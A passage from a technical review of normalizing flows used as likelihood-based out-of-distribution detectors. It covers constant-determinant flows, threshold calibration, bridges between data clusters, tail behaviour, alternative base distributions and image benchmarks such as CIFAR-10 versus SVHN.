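The constant determinant is essential to the argument. Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) also scores an input by its distance from a latent centre, but it trains an ordinary network to pull normal inputs towards that centre. In *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025) show how this can fail for Gaussian data in $d>2$ dimensions. A map that places $x$ at distance $1/(\alpha\|x\|)$ from the centre puts the rarest inputs closest to it, which completely reverses the density order. The average squared distance is $1/(\alpha^2(d-2))$, so increasing $\alpha$ makes the training loss arbitrarily small.

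A flow with a constant determinant cannot do this, because it cannot compress the tails more than the middle. Abu Zaid and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood training of such a flow minimizes the Deep SVDD distance minus the log determinant. Subtracting the log determinant penalizes shrinking all the data towards the centre. *Flow-based SVDD for anomaly detection* (2021) also avoids this collapse by using a flow with a constant determinant to enclose the data in a latent sphere.

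### What the result requires

A real monitor may not meet the conditions for this result. The flow must be flexible enough to approximate the sorting map, and training must find that map. Theorem 4.1 also allows the map to be discontinuous, but real flows are continuous, so they can misorder the densities of some inputs that lie between clusters.

The result also concerns the density in the coordinates that the flow receives. For example, let $x$ lie between 0 and 1 with density $2x$, so that 0.9 is denser than 0.5. If the model receives $z=x^4$ instead, the density in the new coordinate is $1/(2x^2)$. This is 2.0 at $x=0.5$ and 0.62 at $x=0.9$, so the order is reversed. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that an invertible change of coordinates can give every point any desired density level, even if it changes only one coordinate of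 a high-dimensional input.

They conclude that density methods rely on an unstated assumption about which representation is right. Zhang and colleagues reply that an input with zero density keeps zero density in any coordinates, so no change of coordinates can give it a higher density than the normal data. The objection therefore matters most when the OOD source produces inputs that could also have come from the normal source. A change of coordinates with a constant Jacobian determinant, such as a rotation or a common rescaling of all pixels, does not change the density order.

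Some experimental evidence suggests that trained flows come close to the ideal order. Abu Zaid and colleagues fitted flows to a mixture of two Gaussians in 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions. One Gaussian had variance 1 in every coordinate, and the other had variance 5 in half of the coordinates and 0.5 in the rest, so a good fit required different volume changes in different places. The latent norm of the volume-preserving flow stayed monotonically related to the true likelihood up to 128 dimensions.

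The latent norm of a comparable affine flow lost this relationship at 128 dimensions. However, an affine flow's likelihood score also includes its determinant, and the two flows estimated likelihoods about equally well. The experiment therefore supports the volume-preserving flow's order, but it does not show that the affine flow's likelihood score was worse.

A constant determinant guarantees only that the latent norm ranks inputs by the model's density. Abu Zaid and colleagues also write as if it were enough to guarantee a ranking by the true density, but that needs the conditions above.

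### Two ways to set the threshold

In the uniform example, the normal data fill a disc of area 1, and the best model density is $2e^{-2V(x)}$, where $V(x)$ is the area closer to the centre than $x$. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the 5% quantile of the calibration scores. Over normal data, $V$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so the quantile is at $V=0.95$ and the threshold is $2e^{-1.9}\approx0.299$. Every point outside the disc has a model density below 0.271, so the alarm flags all of them. The AUROC is 1, as it would be with the true density. The only false alarms are normal inputs in the outermost 5% of the disc.

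Another operator has no calibration data, so she sets the threshold at the density level above which 95% of the model's own probability lies. The model gives the area up to $V$ a probability of $1-e^{-2V}$, which reaches 95% at $V\approx1.5$, where the density is 0.10. Her alarm accepts an area of 1.5, which includes the whole disc and a ring of area 0.5 around it. It never raises a false alarm, but it misses every OOD input in the ring. The two alarms use the same flow and the same density order, and differ only in the threshold.

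A threshold from the model can be much less accurate in high dimensions. If the normal data fill a ball in 3,072 dimensions, the model's 95% region extends only about 2% further from the centre than the ball, but has about $10^{27}$ times the volume.

The model's 95% region can also be too small. For the two distant clusters with variances 0.2 and 0.1, it contains codes with squared lengths up to about 3,202. Codes from the tight cluster have squared lengths near 2,048, and those from the wide cluster near 4,096. The alarm therefore flags nearly all of the wide cluster, which is half of the normal data, although the operator asked for 5%. A threshold set from calibration data would flag only the outermost tenth of the wide cluster.

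*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) derives regions from the model in this way, but its purpose is to prove properties of a neural network for plausible inputs only, since trying to prove them for all inputs tends to produce meaningless noise images as counterexamples. A constant determinant makes the plausible inputs easy to describe, because the densest region with probability $q$ corresponds to a latent ball whose radius is the $q$ quantile of the base distribution's norm. With a suitable norm, the ball has flat sides, so a verifier can describe it with linear constraints.

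The model assigns the region a probability of exactly $q$, but the region contains that share of the real data only if the flow fits. In the uniform example with a Gaussian base, the 95% ball has radius 2.45 and all the data lie within radius 2, so the ball contains all of them instead of 95%. A user can estimate the real share from the fraction of held-out inputs that fall inside the ball, and then adjust the radius.

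### Comparing values from different models

Density values also matter when a system compares the scores of different models. One common design fits a separate density model to each class and scores an input by the highest density from any model. Let class A be uniform on a disc of area 1 and class B uniform on a disc of area 2 far away, with equal numbers of inputs from each. The true class densities are 1 and 0.5 inside their discs and 0 elsewhere, so an alarm that used them could flag every input outside the discs and none inside.

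The best volume-preserving flow for class A has density 2.0 at the centre and 0.27 at the edge, and the one for class B has 1.0 and 0.14. A point just outside disc A therefore scores higher than a normal input at the edge of disc B. The 5% quantile of all calibration scores is 0.165. If the operator uses it as a common threshold, the alarm flags 10% of normal inputs in class B and none in class A, and it accepts a ring of OOD points with an area of 0.25 around disc A. Each model ranks inputs correctly on its own, so the operator can fix the problem by setting a separate threshold for each class.

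A similar error affects classification. If the two discs overlap so that the centre of B lies just inside the edge of A, the true densities at that point are 1 for A and 0.5 for B. The flows give 0.27 for A and 1.0 for B, so a classifier that picks the higher density chooses the wrong class.

The ratio of two restricted models' densities can also reverse the order. Some detectors divide an input's density under a model of normal data by its density under a broader background model. In one example, the normal data come from the mixture of two Gaussian clusters, and the background is a Gaussian centred on the tight cluster with variance 2 per coordinate. A volume-preserving flow can fit this background exactly, so only the model of the normal data is wrong.

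| | Centre of tight cluster | Centre of wide cluster |
|---|---|---|
| True density of normal data | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Model density of normal data | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Background density | 0.080 | 0.048 |
| True ratio | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| Model ratio | 7.5 | 9.3 |

The true ratio is higher at the tight cluster, but the model's ratio is higher at the wide one. An increasing function $T$ can stretch or shrink the gap between two densities. When the score is the density alone, the size of the gap does not affect the ranking. For the tight cluster to have the higher ratio, though, the gap has to outweigh the difference in background density, and the model makes it too small.

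Scores from successive versions of a monitor are not comparable either. Suppose the normal region in the uniform example grows from area 1 to area 1.5, and the operator retrains the flow but keeps the old threshold of 0.299. The new model density is 1.33 at the centre and 0.18 at the edge, so the alarm flags 25% of normal inputs instead of 5%. The true density of normal inputs falls from 1 to 0.67, so the old threshold applied to true densities would still separate normal from OOD inputs perfectly.

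Scores can shift even if the data stay the same. If retraining doubled the determinant in the original example from 12.6 to 25.1 and changed nothing else, the order would stay the same, but the old threshold would flag 35% of normal inputs. Training settings can cause such shifts. For example, Abu Zaid and colleagues put a prior on the determinant to stop it from exploding, and the prior's strength affects the overall scale. An operator should therefore reset the threshold on calibration data after every retraining.

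### Learning the radial part after training

Draxler and colleagues propose correcting the wrong density values by training the flow with a Gaussian base and replacing the base afterwards. This is possible because the best sorting map is the same for every rotationally symmetric base distribution whose density decreases with distance from the origin.

To do this, an engineer computes the latent radius $r=\|f(x)\|$ of each input in a held-out set of normal data and fits a one-dimensional density $\rho(r)$ to these radii. Spreading the probability at each radius evenly over the sphere of that radius gives the new model density

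$$p_{\text{new}}(x)=|\det J_f|\;\frac{\rho(r)}{D\,\kappa_D\,r^{D-1}},$$

where $D\,\kappa_D\,r^{D-1}$ is the surface area of the sphere. *VeriFlow* uses the same formula to define a base distribution from a chosen distribution of the norm.

In the uniform example, the codes fill a disc of radius 2 evenly, so $\rho(r)=r/2$ up to $r=2$ and zero beyond. Dividing by the circumference $2\pi r$ gives $1/(4\pi)$, and multiplying by the determinant $4\pi$ gives 1. The repaired density is therefore correct everywhere, and the KL divergence falls from 0.307 nats to zero. For the two Gaussian clusters, the repair restores densities of 0.80 and 0.40 at the centres and puts the ratios in the table back in the right order.

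The repaired score still depends only on the latent radius. As long as $\rho(r)/r^{D-1}$ falls with $r$, the repair preserves the density order, so it changes neither the AUROC nor the accepted region of an alarm with a calibrated threshold. It does help with thresholds derived from the model and with comparisons between models. If the flow has put inputs with different true densities at the same radius, the repair gives them all the average density at that radius.

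A careless fit can change the order. If $\rho$ drops to zero too quickly below the smallest radius in the held-out set, the repaired density rises with radius there. Inputs near the latent origin then get low scores, although the original flow gave them the highest. An engineer who only wants to correct the values can prevent this by forcing the fitted density to fall with radius.

Draxler and colleagues left the implementation to future work, and Abu Zaid and colleagues also suggest learning the distribution of the norm in further research. The numbers above measure the repair's effect on an ideal flow. How much it improves a trained flow depends on how accurately that flow ranks the data by density.

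### Scores where there are no data

The ideal order depends on full optimization, and the training loss is a poor guide to whether a flow has achieved it in regions without data. In the uniform example, a flow could match the ideal one except that it maps a patch of outside points with area 0.001 to the latent origin and moves the normal inputs that were there to the edge. These inputs make up 0.1% of the data, and each loses 2 nats of log density, so the average loss is only 0.002 nats higher. But the patch now has a higher density than any normal input, so the AUROC against an OOD source that produces only points from this patch falls from 1 to 0.

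A held-out test set would hardly reveal the change. The log densities of normal inputs have a standard deviation of 0.58 nats, so it would take over 300,000 test inputs to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.001 nats. The increase in training loss depends only on the volume of the patch, not on how many of the deployed system's inputs will fall there.

Zhang and colleagues make the same point about density models in general. In their example, normal data are spread evenly over a million possible inputs, and an OOD source uses 10,000 others. If a model moves 1% of the probability from the normal inputs to the OOD inputs, every OOD input becomes slightly more probable than any normal one, and the average loss rises by about 0.01 nats. If the OOD source has only 100 inputs, the same reversal raises the loss by about 0.0001 nats.

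*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) gives a more extreme example, which it credits to van den Oord and Dambre. A mixture draws 1% of its samples from a good model and 99% from noise. Its log density is at most $\log100$, or 4.61 nats, lower than the good model's for any input. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 0.002 bits per dimension.

Maximum likelihood penalises the two kinds of mistake very differently. The KL divergence becomes infinite if the model gives zero density to a region where data fall, but putting density in an empty region increases the divergence only by leaving less probability for the data. Zhang and colleagues argue that, with limited data, this favours models that spread their probability too widely.

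They also trained PixelCNN++, an image model that predicts each pixel from the previous ones, with an additional objective that lowered the probability of OOD images. The model could still assign high likelihoods to normal images. Models with similar likelihoods on normal data can therefore give very different scores to OOD inputs, and maximum likelihood training does little to favor the model that detects those inputs better.

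## Gaps between clusters, holes and heavy tails

The sorted optimum assumes that a flow can cut the data into pieces and rearrange them. Real flows are continuous, so they can bend and stretch the data but not cut it. This can make them rank empty regions above normal data.

The effect is clearest in one dimension, where a volume-preserving flow is a straight line and its density is a single Gaussian. In this example, half the data cluster around −3 and half around +3, each with standard deviation 0.5. The maximum-likelihood fit has mean 0 and variance 9.25, so its density is 0.131 at the midpoint and 0.081 at the cluster centres. The true densities are about $10^{-8}$ and 0.40. Narrowing the clusters from standard deviation 1 to 0.5 almost empties the gap but hardly changes the model, whose densities at standard deviation 1 are 0.126 and 0.080.

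A detector that raises an alarm below the 5% quantile of the scores of normal data accepts everything between −3.82 and 3.82. With the true density, it would accept two intervals of total length 3.9, about half as much. Raising the threshold does not help, because the detector then rejects the outer sides of the clusters first and the midpoint between them last. Against OOD inputs from a Gaussian around 0 with standard deviation 0.5, the AUROC is practically 0.

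All of this error comes from requiring the map to be continuous. A map that could cut the line and interleave the two clusters would turn these data into a standard Gaussian almost exactly, so the lower bound of Theorem 4.1 is close to zero. The best straight-line map has a KL divergence of 1.11 nats.

### One region, without holes

Although a flow can bend in two or more dimensions, Draxler and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.3 that a smooth volume-preserving flow has exactly as many modes as its base distribution. A mode is a point, or a connected plateau, that is denser than everything immediately around it. Because the flow is continuous, it maps the surroundings of a latent mode to the surroundings of its image in data space, and the constant determinant multiplies all densities there by the same number. The flow therefore preserves every mode and creates no new ones. With a Gaussian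 base, the model has one mode, however many clusters the data have.

The alarm accepts inputs that map into a ball around the latent origin. Because the inverse map is continuous, the accepted region is a continuously deformed ball, so it is in one piece and has no holes.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the highest-scoring inputs in two separate clusters. On the straight line segment joining their latent codes, every point between the endpoints is closer to the origin than the farther code. The inverse map turns this segment into a curve from $a$ to $b$, so every input between them on the curve scores higher than the lower-scoring of the two. The curve has to cross the gap between the clusters, so some inputs in the gap score higher than every normal input in one of the clusters. A threshold high enough to reject the whole gap therefore also rejects that entire cluster.

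The GIN flow that Draxler and colleagues fitted to two Gaussian clusters has such a bridge, a thin strip of high density between the clusters. The true density is 0.80 at one centre and 0.40 at the other. It is above zero in the gap, but any route between the centres passes through a point where it is at most 0.18. By the argument above, every continuous volume-preserving flow scores some such point at least as high as one of the centres.

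Holes cause a slightly different problem. If normal data fill a ring in the plane, a deformed disc that contains the whole ring must also contain its hole. The flow can avoid this by bending the disc into a C that almost closes, but then the alarm flags normal inputs at the opening. In three dimensions, the flow can also close the ring and cover the hole with a thin film of accepted points.

For Hamiltonian flows, Proposition 4.3 limits the joint density of data and momenta. Draxler and colleagues point out that this biases the model if the momenta are independent of the data, because the joint distribution then has at least as many modes as the data. The model's density over the data alone can still have several modes, because a bridge that is narrow in the momentum directions adds little density once the model integrates out the momenta.

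### The width of a bridge

A bridge can be as thin as the flow can make it. Suppose the data are uniform on two regions of area 0.5 each, 3 units apart. If a flow could cut the space between them, the best one could map each region to half of a latent disc of radius 2, with a determinant of 12.6. A continuous flow can come close by moving the half-discs slightly apart and mapping the bridge to the strip between them.

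A bridge 0.01 wide has an area of 0.03, which gives the strip an area of about 0.38 and a width of about 0.09. Moving the codes outward by half that width raises the loss by about 0.04 nats. A bridge 0.001 wide raises it by only 0.004 nats. Maximum likelihood therefore favours thin bridges, though the gain from thinning soon becomes very small. A thinner bridge also needs a steeper map, because the map has to stretch the bridge's width to the full length of the strip, by a factor of 400 for the wider bridge and 4,000 for the thinner one.

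The number of missed detections depends on where the OOD inputs fall. If they are spread evenly over a square of side 10 that contains both clusters, the wider bridge causes the alarm to miss about 3 in 10,000, which would not show up in an AUROC. If they lie on the bridge, the alarm misses nearly all of them. Inputs that blend two kinds of normal data are likely to lie there, since a short bridge has less area than a long one of the same width and so adds less to the loss.

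In this construction the strip runs through the latent origin, so a point in the gap gets the highest score in the whole input space. *Normalizing Flow Sampling with Langevin Dynamics in the Latent Space* (Coeurdoux, Dobigeon and Chainais, 2023) gives a reason to expect something similar with more clusters. It suggests that a flow divides its Gaussian latent space into one cell per cluster, and it cites a theorem about the division into equally probable cells with the least boundary. If the number of cells is at most one more than the number of dimensions, the best division uses a set of equidistant points, and each cell contains everything closest to one of them. The boundaries of these cells all meet at the origin.

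Coeurdoux and colleagues trained a small RealNVP on mixtures of Gaussians in the plane. The estimated KL divergence between its samples and the true distribution grew with the number of clusters, from 0.26 for two to 1.76 for nine, and many samples landed between clusters. They reduced these figures to 0.06 and 0.15 with a sampler that avoids latent regions where the map is very steep. The sampler does not change the trained flow, so the likelihood score stays the same.

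### When the volume change can vary

RealNVP and similar flows can lower the density in a gap by stretching space there, so they can have several modes even with a Gaussian base. In the one-dimensional example, an increasing function can map the data exactly to a standard Gaussian, but it has to be almost flat in the gap. At the midpoint its slope is the ratio of the true density to the Gaussian's, about $3\times10^{-8}$, so its inverse has a slope of about 33 million.

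Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019), in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows*, prove that such steepness is unavoidable. They measure it by the bi-Lipschitz constant, the smallest $M$ for which

$$\frac1M\|z-z'\|\;\le\;\|g(z)-g(z')\|\;\le\;M\|z-z'\|$$

holds for all pairs of latent codes, where $g$ is the map from codes to data. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where it puts probability. If the supports of the base and the data differ in their number of pieces or holes, then $M$ must grow without limit as the model approaches the data distribution. A corollary covers data with a tiny but positive density in the gap: if such data are close to a distribution with a real gap, a good fit still needs a large $M$.

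An alarm can work without a good fit, because the density in the gap only has to fall below the threshold. Suppose $M=10$ in the one-dimensional example. If the midpoint maps to the latent origin, its density is at least 0.04, and about 16% of the model's probability leaks into the gap. The 5% quantile of normal scores corresponds to a density of about 0.05, so the alarm would narrowly reject the gap. With $M=100$, the minimum density is 0.004 and the leak is 1.6%.

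More dimensions could help further, because the flow can spread the leaked probability over a much larger volume. It could then generate many samples between the clusters and still give each a low density, which a volume-preserving flow cannot do.

Experiments show that ordinary flows still leave filaments, or bridges of reduced density. Draxler and colleagues are too general when they write that a flow with variable volume change, shown in the same figure as the GIN flow's bridge, does not have this problem. In *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows*, Schölkopf, Stimper and Hernández-Lobato (2022) fitted a RealNVP with eight coupling layers to several separate clusters and found filaments connecting them. On ring-shaped data, their RealNVP left the rings open.

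Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) measured the effect on OOD scores in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*. They trained a flow with four affine coupling layers on two Gaussian clusters in the plane, then scored OOD inputs from a tight Gaussian halfway between them. The average log density was −3.25 for normal inputs and −4.87 for OOD inputs. For a Gaussian cluster in the plane, the 5% quantile of the log density is 2.0 nats below the mean. A detector that flags inputs below that quantile would have a threshold near −5.25, so it would accept a typical input from the gap. Kamoi and Kobayashi report that the problem became more pronounced in higher dimensions, so their flows apparently made little use of the extra volume.

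The difficulty of making a flow steep is clearest in residual flows. Each layer adds to its input a function whose slope is at most $\kappa<1$, so $L$ layers can reach a bi-Lipschitz constant of at most $\max(1+\kappa,\,1/(1-\kappa))^L$. With $\kappa=0.5$, a residual flow would need at least 25 layers to fit the one-dimensional example exactly. Cornish and colleagues found that a 10-layer residual flow visibly placed probability outside the data, while a 100-layer flow did better. Moving $\kappa$ towards 1 also allows a steeper flow, but it can greatly increase the variance of the log-determinant estimates.

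Most other flows have no built-in limit on steepness. They can become so steep in training that a computer cannot invert them accurately, so their density values may also be inaccurate. Limiting $M$ makes a flow more numerically stable, but Cornish and colleagues show that it also restricts the distributions the flow can fit.

### Tails

A limit on steepness also fixes the kind of tails a model can have. Let $x_0$ be the input that a flow maps to the latent origin, and let $r$ be the distance of $x$ from $x_0$. If the flow has bi-Lipschitz constant $M$, the latent norm of $x$ lies between $r/M$ and $Mr$, and the determinant lies between $M^{-D}$ and $M^D$. With a Gaussian base, therefore,

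$$-\frac{M^2r^2}{2}-D\log M\;\le\;\log p_\theta(x)+\frac D2\log 2\pi\;\le\;-\frac{r^2}{2M^2}+D\log M .$$

The log density falls quadratically in every direction. Many real quantities have heavier tails, with log densities that fall in proportion to $r$ or even to $\log r$. An affine coupling can produce heavier tails than the bound allows if its log scale grows without limit. For example, multiplying one Gaussian coordinate by the exponential of another gives a heavy-tailed result.

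Light model tails cause false alarms if the operator takes the threshold from the model. Suppose the data follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails and variance 3, and a one-dimensional volume-preserving flow fits a Gaussian with the same variance. An alarm set to flag the 0.1% of the model's probability with the lowest density will flag 1.1% of normal inputs. These inputs are rare but legitimate extremes. The model still ranks inputs correctly by density, because both densities fall steadily with distance from zero, so a threshold set from calibration data removes the excess false alarms.

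Calibration does not help if the data's tails differ between directions. Suppose the data follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that negative values are impossible. The best volume-preserving flow gives a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. An alarm calibrated to flag 5% of in-distribution inputs accepts values from about −1 to 3. The upper limit is right, but because the Gaussian is symmetric, the alarm also accepts impossible values down to −1. The model assigns a higher density to the impossible value −0.5 than to the legitimate value 3.

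The same thing happens between coordinates with different tails. Suppose one coordinate follows the Student t distribution above, rescaled to variance 1, and another independently follows a standard Gaussian. A flow that only rescales coordinates then has circular density contours. If the operator calibrates the alarm to flag 0.1% of normal inputs, the heavy-tailed coordinate increases the radius of the accepted circle to about 7.5. The alarm then misses an input seven standard deviations from the mean in the Gaussian coordinate, although normal data almost never lie that far out. A more flexible flow may reduce this error by mixing the coordinates nonlinearly. Replacing the radial part after training cannot reduce it, because that changes all directions in the same way.

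### Base distributions with several modes

Draxler and colleagues suggest giving the base distribution several modes, so that the model has them too, by Proposition 4.3. They did not test this. GIN already had such a base, with one Gaussian per class. For a volume-preserving flow, each component needs its own variance, because the flow cannot enlarge a tight cluster and shrink a wide one. With variances of 0.2 and 0.1 and the right centres, the base alone would fit the two-cluster example exactly.

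Two modes do not guarantee separate accepted regions. In $D$ dimensions, the codes from a standard Gaussian component lie about $\sqrt D$ from its centre. For 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a small grey image, a ball that holds 95% of them has a radius of about 29. Unless the centres of two such balls are more than 58 standard deviations apart, the balls overlap and form a single connected accepted region.

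Kamoi and Kobayashi needed large distances between the components of the base distribution. They fixed the components in advance and assigned each training image to one by its label or by clustering. On two-dimensional data, a base with two components lowered the average score of the OOD inputs in the gap from −4.87 to −40.11. They then trained Glow on Fashion-MNIST images of trousers and sneakers, with component centres 100 standard deviations apart. The average log-likelihood of handwritten digits fell from about −1,370 with a single Gaussian to −2,680.

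Giving each component simpler data does not by itself explain the gain. Glow with a single Gaussian gave the digits −1,790 when trained only on trousers and −1,600 when trained only on sneakers. Components with lighter tails than a Gaussian worked at much smaller distances, which fits the argument about overlapping balls. The method had only a limited effect on Glow with more varied colour photographs. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that it is hard to apply unless the data form distant clusters with little variation inside each.

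Schölkopf and colleagues let the base learn its own shape. They draw a code from a standard Gaussian and keep it with probability $a(z)$, which a neural network computes; otherwise they draw again. If 99 draws in a row fail, they keep the hundredth regardless. For $T$ draws at most, the base density is

$$p_T(z)=(1-\alpha)\,\frac{a(z)\,\pi(z)}{Z}+\alpha\,\pi(z),\qquad \alpha=(1-Z)^{T-1},$$

where $\pi$ is the Gaussian density and $Z$ the average acceptance probability. Where the network sets $a(z)$ near zero, it opens a gap or a hole in the latent space. The forced acceptance leaves a little density there, which is negligible unless $Z$ is small: with $T=100$, $\alpha$ is about $10^{-30}$ for $Z=0.5$ and 0.006 for $Z=0.05$. Nobody can compute $Z$ exactly, but with a large $T$ an error in $Z$ shifts all scores equally, so it would not affect a calibrated alarm.

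They compared this resampled base with a single Gaussian and a mixture of ten Gaussians, using RealNVP with 16 layers. The KL divergences were:

| Target in the plane | Gaussian base | Mixture base | Resampled base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| Eight Gaussians in a circle | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Two rings | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.4 |

The differences between columns are more informative than the values themselves. A divergence above 10 is inconsistent with the accurate densities that Schölkopf and colleagues show for the rings. The target density may not have integrated to one, which would have added a constant to each value in the row. The resampled base gave the lowest divergence for all three targets and was the only base that closed the rings.

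The advantage shrinks for images. On CIFAR-10, the resampled base reduced Glow's bits per dimension from 3.403 to 3.399 with eight layers per level, and from 3.283 to 3.282 with 32. For these images, Schölkopf and colleagues had to split the base into independent factors of fewer than 100 dimensions each, because the number of samples needed to estimate $Z$ grows exponentially with dimension. They also modelled the shapes of a small molecule, and the resampled base again did best. The mixture base was unstable to train and fitted the individual coordinates worse than a plain Gaussian. Schölkopf and colleagues did not test OOD detection.

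### Several maps instead of one

In *Piecewise Normalizing Flows*, Bevins, Handley and Gessey-Jones (2024) cluster the data before training and fit a separate flow to each cluster. They choose the number of clusters using a score that compares how close points are to their own cluster and to the others. The model density is the sum of the flows' densities, weighted by cluster size. The method can handle a ring as well as separate clusters, because the clustering algorithm can cut the ring into arcs that a flow can fit easily.

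The reported KL divergences do not show a clear gain over a single flow. On two rings, the values were $0.031\pm0.032$ for the piecewise model and $0.015\pm0.078$ for one masked autoregressive flow. On two moons, the single flow's value was $-0.054\pm0.009$. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so the estimates contain more error than the stated ranges suggest. The plots do show bridges in the single flow that are absent from the piecewise model. Bevins and colleagues measure computation by multiplying training steps, data points and model size, and by this measure the piecewise model needed less than a quarter of the single flow's computation.

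If the separate flows preserve volume, the operator needs one threshold per cluster, for the same reason as when each class has its own density model.

Other designs give up strict invertibility. *Variations and Relaxations of Normalizing Flows* (Kelly, Piedras and colleagues, 2023) describes layers that fold the data, for example by taking the absolute value. Folding the line at zero would place the clusters at −3 and +3 on top of each other, and a straight line could then fit them almost perfectly. The fit would be worse if the clusters were not mirror images.

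Cornish and colleagues replace the single map with a continuous family of maps and choose one at random for each sample, which lets the model redirect samples that would otherwise land in a gap. A model with ten such layers beat a 100-layer residual flow on every tabular dataset they tried. The density becomes an integral over the family, so a monitor would have to estimate each score by sampling.

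In *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning*, Feng, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested several base distributions directly on OOD detection. They fitted Glow to the class scores of an object detector and used the density to recognize objects of unknown classes. Their own base distribution is resampled, with a separate acceptance function for each class. They trained it with an information bottleneck loss, which balances fitting the overall density against making the class predictable from the latent code.

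| Base distribution | AUROC, Pascal VOC | AUROC, MS COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.915 | 0.924 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| Resampled | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mixture per class | 0.923 | 0.930 |
| Resampled per class | 0.919 | 0.924 |
| Mixture per class, bottleneck loss | 0.934 | 0.924 |
| Resampled per class, bottleneck loss | 0.946 | 0.934 |

Without the new loss, no base beat the Gaussian's AUROC by more than 0.009 on Pascal VOC or 0.006 on MS COCO. The best results on both datasets came with the new loss, which also uses the class labels differently, so the table is weak evidence that bridges had caused many missed detections. A volume-preserving flow might gain more than Glow from a new base, because it depends entirely on its base to lower the density in a gap, while Glow can already do so by itself.

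Feng and colleagues also ran their method on a flying inspection robot. They trained a detector on synthetic images of a valve and a crawler robot, and counted every real object as OOD. All methods did worse than on the benchmarks, perhaps because the synthetic images were so realistic. The new base still outperformed the alternatives and added little running time, but start-up takes longer because the system has to estimate the normalizing constant by sampling.

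## Image tests in which unfamiliar data scored higher

The best-known failures of likelihood scores involve whole data sets of images, not just points in a narrow gap. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a small Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images, and then scored SVHN, a set of house-number photographs of the same size. They ran a parallel test on small grey images, with clothing from Fashion-MNIST as normal data and handwritten digits from MNIST as OOD data. The table gives the average scores in bits per dimension, where a lower score means higher density.

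| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, training set | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Normal, test set | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| OOD (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| One constant grey or black image | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The gap between the CIFAR-10 and SVHN scores is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. The whole histogram of SVHN scores lies to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram, so a few outliers do not explain the gap. The constant images scored highest.

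Glow also scored SVHN above the normal data when trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, or on ImageNet, a large, varied photograph collection. The ImageNet model also scored CIFAR-10 slightly higher than the normal data. PixelCNN (the predecessor of PixelCNN++) and a variational autoencoder, which has a latent space but no invertible map, scored the unfamiliar data higher in both main pairings. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models barely changed the gap. Stopping training early would not have helped either, since SVHN scored higher throughout training.

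In the reverse pairings, the familiar data scored higher. A Glow trained on SVHN assigned lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, and one trained on MNIST assigned lower likelihoods to Fashion-MNIST than to MNIST. The SVHN model scored SVHN test images at 2.057 bits per dimension, only 0.33 better than the CIFAR-10 model scored the same images, so most of what a flow learns from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles apparently also applies to SVHN's house numbers.

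Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, repeated these tests with two flows and reported AUROCs:

| Normal data | OOD data | RealNVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.529 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.691 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
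| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.108 | 0.133 |
| Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST (printed letters) | 0.721 | 0.802 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.9999 | 0.9996 |

When CIFAR-10 is the normal data, an SVHN image scores higher than a CIFAR-10 image about 95% of the time. Flagging high scores instead of low ones would not solve this, because the detector would then accept random noise.

### A Glow with constant volume

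RealNVP and Glow do not preserve volume, so a constant determinant cannot explain their failures. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that the freedom to change volume was the cause. They split Glow's score into its two terms and found that the base term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, roughly as it should be. The log determinant was clearly higher for SVHN, by enough to outweigh the difference in the base term.

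They also had a theoretical reason to suspect the determinant term. Maximum likelihood rewards a large determinant, which makes the flow more sensitive to small changes in the input, whereas many standard training penalties make a network less sensitive. They noticed, too, that the published code for Glow passes each scale through a sigmoid, which keeps it below one, so the coupling layers can only shrink volume. This version still gave OOD images high scores.

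To isolate the effect, they trained CV-Glow, a Glow with constant volume. They replaced the affine coupling layers with additive ones, as in NICE, and kept Glow's 1×1 convolutions. A 1×1 convolution multiplies the vector of channel values at every pixel position by the same matrix $U_k$. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$, the log determinant is

$$HW\sum_k \log|\det U_k|,$$

which does not depend on the input, so CV-Glow is a volume-preserving flow.

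In the ordinary Glow, SVHN scored higher than the CIFAR-10 training images because of the log determinant. SVHN still scored higher without that term, because its base term was then higher too.

### The variance argument

The constant determinant makes the score simpler to analyse, and Nalisnick and colleagues used this to look for a cause. They approximated the log density by a quadratic function around a point $x_0$ and assumed that the normal data and the OOD data both have their mean there. The linear terms then cancel, and the difference in average score is

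$$\mathbb E_{\text{out}}[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb E_{\text{in}}[\log p_\theta]\;\approx\;\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\big\{H\,(\Sigma_{\text{out}}-\Sigma_{\text{in}})\big\},$$

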